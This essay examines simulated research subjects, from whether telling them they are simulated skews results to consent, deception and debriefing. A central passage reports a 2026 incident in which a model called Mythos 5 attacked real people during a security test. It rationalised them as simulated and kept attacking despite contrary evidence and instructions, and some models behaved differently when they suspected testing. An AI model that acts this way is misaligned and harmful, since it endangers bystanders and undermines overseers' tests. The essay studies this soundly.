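(70 − 64) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 30 percentage points.

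A notice that convinced nobody would have no effect, even if the belief itself would have had a large one. The calculation also fails if the notice affects people in some other way, such as by making them feel watched. The researcher could check for this with a third copy of the town, where the newspaper reports that economists are studying a real town.

An experimenter could make a notice telling subjects that they are simulated more convincing by displaying it in a window in mid-air, as in Bostrom's example. But then she would also be measuring how people react to a miracle. A mid-air window advertising soap would not work as a control, because it would also give people good reason to think the world was simulated.

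One experiment with AI systems comes close to this design, although its notices said that the situation was *real*. It followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute. The people had nothing to do with the test, but the model had described them as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack.

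During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that instead of the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 attacked a software developer's project. They added up to 16 pieces of information to it, stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue, this time with simulated replies so that nobody could get hurt. They also asked the model directly about the developer and what the test allowed.

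With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But even with all 16 insertions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the seven models they compared, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

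If Mythos 5 believed the insertions, it can't have attacked because it thought the developer was simulated. But it may not have believed them while it was working. It sometimes noticed that the edited summary contradicted itself, which is a risk for any simulator who edits her subjects' memories. Disbelief would also have been correct, since the developer in these reruns was simulated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

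Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. It often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also have this file, so it is very weak evidence that the developer was an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which led to the conclusion that the developer was simulated. An honest but careless reasoner would probably make some mistakes in the other direction too.

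The incident also gives testers a reason not to discard a run on the grounds that the subject noticed the simulation and would have behaved differently in reality. Mythos 5 took real people for simulated ones, and some models say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. A subject that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real may therefore represent its target quite well. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated.

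Their method also offers a way to check whether subjects believe a notice. The bank researcher could copy a depositor, ask the copy whether the town is real and leave the original undisturbed. However, the copies of Mythos 5 that answered questions said the developer was real, while the copies that continued the task attacked him and often claimed he was simulated. A depositor's answer to a question about the notice may likewise be a poor guide to what she believes while deciding whether to join the queue.

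## Is it wrong to keep a conscious subject uninformed?

A researcher who simulates a bank's depositors can copy them, rewind their mornings and choose what their newspaper prints. None of them has agreed to this, and she can't ask them without telling them that they are simulated. If they are conscious, the ignorance that makes her experiment valid also prevents them from giving informed consent.

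Informed consent is one of the most important rules in research on humans. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments, describes a subject's voluntary consent as "absolutely essential". Bioethicists now treat informed consent as the core of their field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

### Is there anyone to wrong?

If the townspeople feel nothing, it is hard to see how hiding the truth could wrong them. Some philosophers think an agent with its own goals could matter morally even without feelings, so some of the problem might remain. But most of the objections below assume a conscious subject who can suffer, be fooled or have a bad life.

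Nobody knows which programs, if any, are conscious. Saad thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they become feasible, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious. In 2023, he found it unclear whether the methods behind current AI systems could produce consciousness at all, and it remains unclear.

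Greene argues that for simulated people to behave as real people would, the computations behind their behaviour will probably have to match those in a human mind very closely. He says most philosophers of mind think the right computations produce a mind whatever they run on, and on that view such people would be conscious. So the more useful the depositors are to researchers as stand-ins for real ones, the stronger the case that they have feelings.

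A low probability doesn't make the problem small, either. If the researcher simulates a town of 5,000 people 1,000 times and thinks there is a 1% chance that they feel anything, she has either five million conscious subjects or none, so she can't treat the risk as a slight wrong to a few people.

### What researchers may hide from people

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive human volunteers, but only if the study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. They may never deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data.

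Research funded by the US government must follow the Common Rule, which lets an ethics board waive consent under certain conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. The study must be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also give subjects the relevant information afterwards.

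The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, is stricter. Doctors must tell participants about a study's aims, methods and risks, and about their right to leave at any time. A legal representative may consent for someone who can't, but if the participant can express a refusal, doctors must still respect it. The pursuit of knowledge may never take precedence over a participant's rights and interests.

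These rules protect humans, so none of them would bind the bank researcher. They are still a useful check on whether she is asking to do something nobody would let her do to a real town.

She could probably meet the conditions about value and necessity. Bank failures ruin people, and the earlier sections gave reasons to think that informed depositors might behave differently. She would fail the condition about distress, because she intends to make people believe they have lost their savings, and within their world they will have lost them. Bank failure is a risk of daily life, but real depositors face only a small chance of it, and she has made it certain for hers. The historians who rerun the summer of 1914 would violate this condition far more seriously.

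Other simulations would be easier to justify. If a researcher wanted to know whether simulated townspeople choose bread by price or by smell, the risk to them would be minimal, though there would still be problems with consent, withdrawal and debriefing.

### Asking someone who does not exist yet

Consent normally comes before the experiment, but a simulated subject may not exist until the experiment begins. Miller (2017) discusses this problem for robots in *Responsible research for the construction of maximally humanlike automata*. He imagines a robot that people couldn't tell from a human after, say, two hours in its company. He thinks it might deserve the same protection as a human research subject. But the experiments that produce it are themselves research, and it can't agree to them before it exists.

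Parents don't get a child's consent before creating it either, but Miller replies that a pregnancy isn't research, since nobody is testing a hypothesis or comparing the fetus with a control group. He also considers asking the machine for consent repeatedly while engineers assemble it, but by the time it could understand the question, they would already have done the work it was being asked about. The finished machine might approve retrospectively, or it might object. Miller thinks that even one objection would mean researchers had experimented on someone without consent. Since nobody can guarantee that there will be none, he concludes that an ethics board couldn't approve the research.

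That standard seems too strict. A child whose parents enrolled her in a medical trial may object when she grows up, but few people think this makes all research on children wrong. Miller answers that parents consent to a particular experiment on a child, not to research that brings the child into existence. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why it should make a later objection decisive only when the research created the subject.

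The paradox also covers only part of the researcher's problem, because Miller's argument is about creating the depositor, and the researcher must still justify the concealment every day after that. By the Sunday before the bank fails, the depositor exists, can read, and could say whether she wants to take part. The researcher doesn't ask her because the question would reveal the simulation.

One possible justification is that the depositor should be glad of the experiment, because she has a good life and would not otherwise have existed. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) considers this defence in the imagined case of Emma, a working computer model of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers want to know whether she would turn against people, so they repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, where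 she seems to have opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again.

Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma's makers could make up for this by giving her a great deal of pleasure. They expect that companies would rarely pay for this, just as most farmers don't give cattle happy lives. They also think that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague after helping her get a large pay rise. Giving pleasure to a later Emma also doesn't compensate the earlier ones her makers deleted.

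The depositor's case differs from the colleague's in one way, because the colleague would have existed without the theft. But parents also give their children life, and that doesn't entitle them to lie to a grown daughter about who she is for as long as it suits them.

### Leaving and being told

A volunteer who regrets joining a study can walk out of the laboratory, but the simulated depositor can leave only if the researcher stops running her or moves her to another simulated place. She can't request either if she doesn't know she is in a simulation.

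The researcher could instead watch for signs that the subject wants to stop. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* reports how people who work in animal research discussed a story in which aliens experiment on humans without their consent. One pointed out that an experimenter can look for signs of assent or dissent even without a shared language, as some researchers now try to do with animals. Another suggested working only with individuals who can agree.

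Signs of dissent would be hard to read in the town. A rat that backs away from an apparatus is avoiding the experiment, but a depositor who curses the bank or says she can't go on is reacting to her misfortune. The researcher can't tell from her reaction whether she would refuse to be a subject if she understood the choice. Someone who would have refused might also look content.

Debriefing is possible in principle, but many simulations would leave no time for it. The deception in a psychology experiment lasts perhaps an hour, and the volunteer then learns the truth and has the rest of her life to use it. If the researcher deletes the town after collecting her data, the experiment will have lasted the depositor's whole life. Even if the researcher told the depositor in the final minute, she would have no chance to use what she had learned.

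### The interest in knowing

Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for telling subjects the truth. People should be able to direct their own lives, and they can't if someone else has arranged their beliefs about their situation. Bradley and Saad argue that one can object to what Emma's makers do without thinking all lying is wrong. We condemn a man who lies about his military service to gain an advantage, even if nobody is much harmed. Emma's makers deceive her constantly, about nearly everything, and not mainly for her benefit.

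They also object to surveillance. Emma's makers monitor her thoughts as well as her behaviour, usually without her knowledge, because they want to know how she thinks when she believes she is alone. The bank researcher may not need to monitor her depositors' thoughts, but she sees what they do in private.

Ignorance can also harm a subject's interests as she herself understands them. The young clerk who is saving for a pension goes without things she wants to provide for an old age that the researcher knows she won't reach, because the run will end in two weeks. If she had been told, she would have bought a boat instead of saving.

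The researcher's possible defence, that she has kept quiet but told no lies, becomes weak once she starts repairing the simulation. If a physicist in the town builds a detector to find out whether the world is simulated, and the researcher feeds it a false reading, she has answered a sincere question with a falsehood. A subject who asks and is deceived is wronged more than one who never asks, so the wrong may be greatest in a town full of curious people.

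### How much would she be wrong about?

If the depositor's bank, kitchen table and town don't exist because they are simulated, then nearly everything she believes is false, and concealing her status keeps her in that error. Chalmers holds that they do exist. He argues that a photon is anything that behaves as photons do in physical theory, and that physical theories describe the structure of the world, not what it is made of. If a pattern of bits has that structure, the bits make up real photons, and also a real table. On his view, the depositor is right to believe that her table has four legs.

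It would follow that someone can be unaware of being simulated without being badly mistaken about ordinary life. Chalmers is also tempted to say that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one if the two worlds have the same structure and contain corresponding minds.

His critics find this too easy. Terry Horgan relies on the intuition that a brain in a vat, fed false sensations, would be systematically wrong about its surroundings. He argues that experience acquaints us directly with properties such as shape and distance. When the depositor thinks the bank is across the street, she means a particular spatial relation, and nothing inside the computer stands in that relation.

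Chalmers replies by comparing space to colour. We see an apple as if a simple, primitive redness covered its surface. Science has found no such quality there, but apples are still red. He thinks much the same is true of space. Physics has shown that it isn't the fixed, absolute container we seem to perceive, but tall people are still tall. Horgan accepts the argument for colour but not for space.

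Christopher Peacocke objects that something could play part of the role of space without being space. In a two-dimensional world of sounds, two sounds might affect each other only if they were close in pitch, just as nearby objects affect each other in our world. Peacocke holds that pitch would still not be a third dimension of space. Chalmers answers that if pitch also produced our experiences of that dimension, and had always produced them, we would conclude that one dimension of our space was made of pitch. He allows that the case is less clear if pitch produced no such experiences.

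Grace Helton's objection is more directly about how subjects are treated. A simulator might make only one person conscious and surround her with non-conscious imitations of a husband, children and friends. Helton argues that for many people, losing knowledge of other minds would be worse than losing almost any other knowledge. Chalmers agrees that such a life would be very bad, but he thinks this is mainly because the other minds are missing, rather than because she doesn't know about them. If her family were conscious but she lacked good reason to believe it, she would have lost much less.

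Chalmers's argument about tables concerns people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation. The bank researcher might instead start her town on a Monday morning with adults who remember childhoods that never took place. Those memories would be false even if Chalmers is right about tables. The depositors will also be wrong about why their bank failed, who is watching them and how long they have left. These may be a small share of their beliefs, but most people would put them among the beliefs they care most about getting right.

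### Would telling her be kind?

The best argument for keeping a subject uninformed for her own sake is that the truth might make her miserable. Debriefing often relieves human subjects. Milgram's volunteers, for example, could learn that they had hurt nobody. But the simulated depositor would learn that the bank's failure hurt everyone it seemed to hurt, and that somebody had caused it on purpose.

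The psychologists' code lets them delay or withhold information for humane or scientific reasons if they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. But a researcher who has created a painful secret isn't the best judge of whether revealing it would be kind, particularly when silence also protects her data. She could ask an independent person to decide, or ask the subject whether she wants to learn something upsetting about her origins.

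Relying on Chalmers to defend silence makes it harder to argue that learning the truth would distress the depositor. If a simulated life is about as good as any other, she loses little by not knowing that hers is simulated. But the news should also be less terrible, and a careful explanation might get her through it. The two defences can both succeed only if she would be distressed by something that, on reflection, doesn't matter very much. That is possible, since people are often upset by things that shouldn't upset them.

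Telling people the truth also doesn't protect them from the experiment itself. Slater and colleagues avoided Milgram's main deception by using a virtual victim. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* observes that research norms generally condemn deception, especially where violence is involved, which makes virtual experiments attractive. But it also quotes a critic who thought the virtual version could still traumatise participants. Similarly, a simulated depositor who had been told the truth might still be terrified when the bank closed.

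When a simulation is a safety test, the argument for keeping the subject uninformed is that it protects other people. If the bank's lending agent knew which loans were simulated, it could behave well on those and cheat real borrowers. Preventing that is a better reason for deception than curiosity about 1914. Bradley and Saad object to a similar argument for destroying dangerous versions of Emma, because her makers knew about the danger when they decided to create her. The objection also applies to deceiving her, and Bradley and Saad think it would be better to delay making such beings until there is a decent way to treat them. But once a dangerous agent exists, its makers can't undo that decision, and a borrower it was about to cheat would probably want them to test it.

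### Two hidden experimenters

In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) thinks a future society will very likely be able to make large numbers of completely realistic simulations of the past, will want to, and will overcome any ethical and legal obstacles. He concludes that we are probably living in one. In *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation*, a message to a mailing list that October, he listed the uses whose ethical and legal issues he had in mind: nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence and backing up civilisation in dangerous times.

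Some uses of simulation justify concealment better than others. A backup of civilisation might be for the benefit of the people in it, and could probably work just as well if they knew they were simulated. Someone who wants to revisit her youth may prefer companions who think it is 1985, but that is a poor reason to deceive thousands of them. Historical research and safety testing offer stronger reasons for concealment, because their results may depend on the subjects' ignorance.

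Jenkins's prediction about the law also supports his conclusion that we are simulated. Greene mentions that advanced civilisations might find ancestor simulations immoral and not run them. If they did run them but had to tell the inhabitants they were simulated, almost everyone who hadn't been told would be real. So Jenkins's conclusion depends on future lawmakers allowing people to run the simulations without telling the inhabitants.

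He expects simulators to end such worlds when the technology to make them becomes widely available, which he puts at about 2050, to prevent simulations within simulations. Planning beyond that date would therefore be futile, he says. If he is right, billions of people are saving for pensions that the simulators know nobody will collect, and the simulators would have to delay the end to tell anyone the truth afterwards.

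Stanisław Lem's story *Non Serviam* (1971) is written as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who creates conscious beings called personoids in a mathematical world inside a computer. He keeps his existence hidden from them, though he has a bad conscience about it, and listens to them debate whether they have a creator. One argues that a creator who left them in doubt about his existence can't fairly demand their love or punish them for withholding it.

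Dobb thinks this reasoning is sound. He could attach another machine to serve as an afterlife, reward the personoids who believed in him and torment the rest, but he says this would be a shameless abuse of power over innocent beings, and he asks nothing of them. He knows that the university will one day no longer want to pay for the electricity and will make him switch the computer off, and he intends to delay this as long as he can.

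Dobb has a better motive for silence than the bank researcher, since he isn't protecting any data, and a creator who announced himself might find it hard to avoid being worshipped. But his silence also prevents the personoids from pleading for their world. Even if they don't care who made them, they might care very much that their world could end if the university stopped paying for its electricity. Dobb could tell them about that risk without asking them to love him.

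### Agreeing and then forgetting

The bank researcher might look for people who agree to be deceived. US rules already let adults agree in advance to be misled about the purpose of some brief, harmless behavioural studies. The researcher could explain everything to a volunteer, get her agreement, copy her mind into the town and remove the copy's memory of the conversation.

Getting a volunteer's consent beforehand respects her autonomy at the start but not later. Once she has forgotten agreeing, she can't change her mind, so the researcher would need her to approve, in advance, a rule for ending her participation. She also could consent only to what she knew about. A volunteer who agreed to live through one bank failure has not agreed to have 1,000 copies of herself live through it, even though each copy once remembered agreeing.

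Using only volunteers makes the results less valid, mostly because volunteers can differ from other people. Suppose that 10% of people would agree to have their memories removed, and that they are unusually calm. When the bank is in trouble, 40% of them withdraw their money, compared with 70% of everyone else. In a real town, 67% of people would then withdraw their money, compared with 40% in a town of volunteers. The researcher could correct for this only if she knew how the volunteers differed from other people, which is hard to learn when the others refuse to take part.

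Removing the memory can also change the person, because the conversation will have set off other thoughts. The volunteer may be left with a vague unease about banks. Getting consent is even harder when subjects have no earlier life. The researcher would first have to let them grow up somewhere they knew to be simulated, ask them there, and then replace their memories with a false past in the town. Bradley and Saad would also give little weight to consent from a subject whose makers had shaped her to give it.

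### Telling them afterwards

If the researcher tells the depositors everything after the bank run and lets them live on, the data she has already collected are unaffected. This comes closest to the debriefing that psychologists owe their volunteers. The depositors could then make informed decisions about their own lives, and could demand an apology, contact with people outside the simulation, or improvements to their world, although they still wouldn't have consented to the earlier deception.

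Letting the inhabitants live out their lives would take far more computing. A bank run might last a fortnight, whereas the average depositor may have 40 years to live, or about 1,040 fortnights. If the town needs the same amount of computing throughout, enough for 1,000 fortnight-long simulations wouldn't quite be enough for one town whose people live out their lives. One simulation would be too few to show the researcher a pattern. She could save the towns and resume them when computing became cheaper, since the inhabitants wouldn't notice the gap, but they would then depend on a promise that her successors might break.

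Letting people withdraw their data would distort the results as well. Suppose 60 of 100 depositors lost their savings, and half of those 60 are angry enough to withdraw their data, but nobody else does. Of the 70 who remain, 30 lost their savings, so the bank's failure would appear to have ruined 43% of depositors instead of 60%.

If a study follows simulated people until they die, they can't be debriefed afterwards unless the simulator gives them some further life. Similarly, if the simulator rewinds and reruns Monday morning, the people in the discarded version never reach the debriefing, and debriefing their replacements doesn't make up for leaving the originals uninformed.

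### Guardians

If the subjects can't consent, an independent guardian could act for them. The guardian would know that the town was simulated, and could refuse an experiment or stop it if the suffering became too great. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting conscious emulations depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would probably do this better than one central authority. The bank researcher controls everything that happens to her depositors, so it would be unwise to rely on her good character alone.

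A guardian needn't tell the subjects anything, so their behaviour is undisturbed. If she stops the worst panics, however, the researcher learns how often panics become severe but not how severe ones end. Having a guardian also doesn't amount to consent, because she can judge whether a depositor is suffering too much but not whether that depositor would rather know the truth.

### Subjects who feel nothing, or nothing bad

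Saad suggests replacing some experiments on people and animals with experiments on simulated counterparts that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. For instance, researchers sometimes infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. If they could simulate an infected body without simulating a mind, volunteers wouldn't have to take that risk.

An unconscious stand-in works well if the response under study doesn't depend on feeling. A simulated immune system can fight a virus without anyone feeling ill. Panic is harder to study this way, because a depositor who could have only pleasant experiences would teach the researcher nothing about people who fear losing their homes. A depositor who felt nothing would have to act frightened without being frightened, and if Greene is right about the computations this takes, a program that could do it accurately in every situation might well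 be conscious. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature rule out an unconscious but perfect functional copy of a person, though he isn't certain, and he leaves open whether a program could copy the behaviour alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* mentions the hope that computer models will one day let doctors compare treatments without experimenting on patients. It also notes that treatments that work very well in test tubes and mice often do nothing for humans, or harm them. The researcher would likewise have to compare her unfeeling depositors with records of real bank failures before trusting them as substitutes.

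She should also be careful about mixing conscious subjects with imitations. If she makes one depositor conscious and fills the rest of the town with imitations, she deceives one person instead of 5,000. But that depositor is then in the situation that Helton describes and Chalmers agrees is very bad. The depositor's children are imitations that don't love her, and telling her the truth would be crueller than if the whole town were conscious.

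### A general warning

The researcher could announce that some towns are simulated without saying which. As discussed earlier, this doesn't damage the experiment if real people receive the same warning, so it suits only studies of living people.

Warning subjects that they may be simulated isn't the same as getting their consent, since they can't decline to be in the world they are in. But the warning is true, and it lets them plan for both possibilities. The uncertainty may even improve the conduct of an agent that handles a bank's loans, for example.

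Some AI developers already keep their models uninformed in a similar way, although nobody knows whether the models are conscious. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. It hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust the company when it matters. Anthropic uses the document in training, so Claude can learn from it that such tests take place, but not whether it is in one.

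Lukas Finnveden suggests a firmer promise in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). A developer would reserve a special phrase and commit never to deceive a model in any message that contained it. Testers could still invent scenarios as long as they left the phrase out, and since ordinary users wouldn't use it either, a model couldn't infer from its absence whether it was being tested. The developer could then use the phrase to make the model a real offer or to tell it the truth after a test. The promise would have almost no effect on the validity of tests, but a single tester who used the phrase in a lie could make it worthless.
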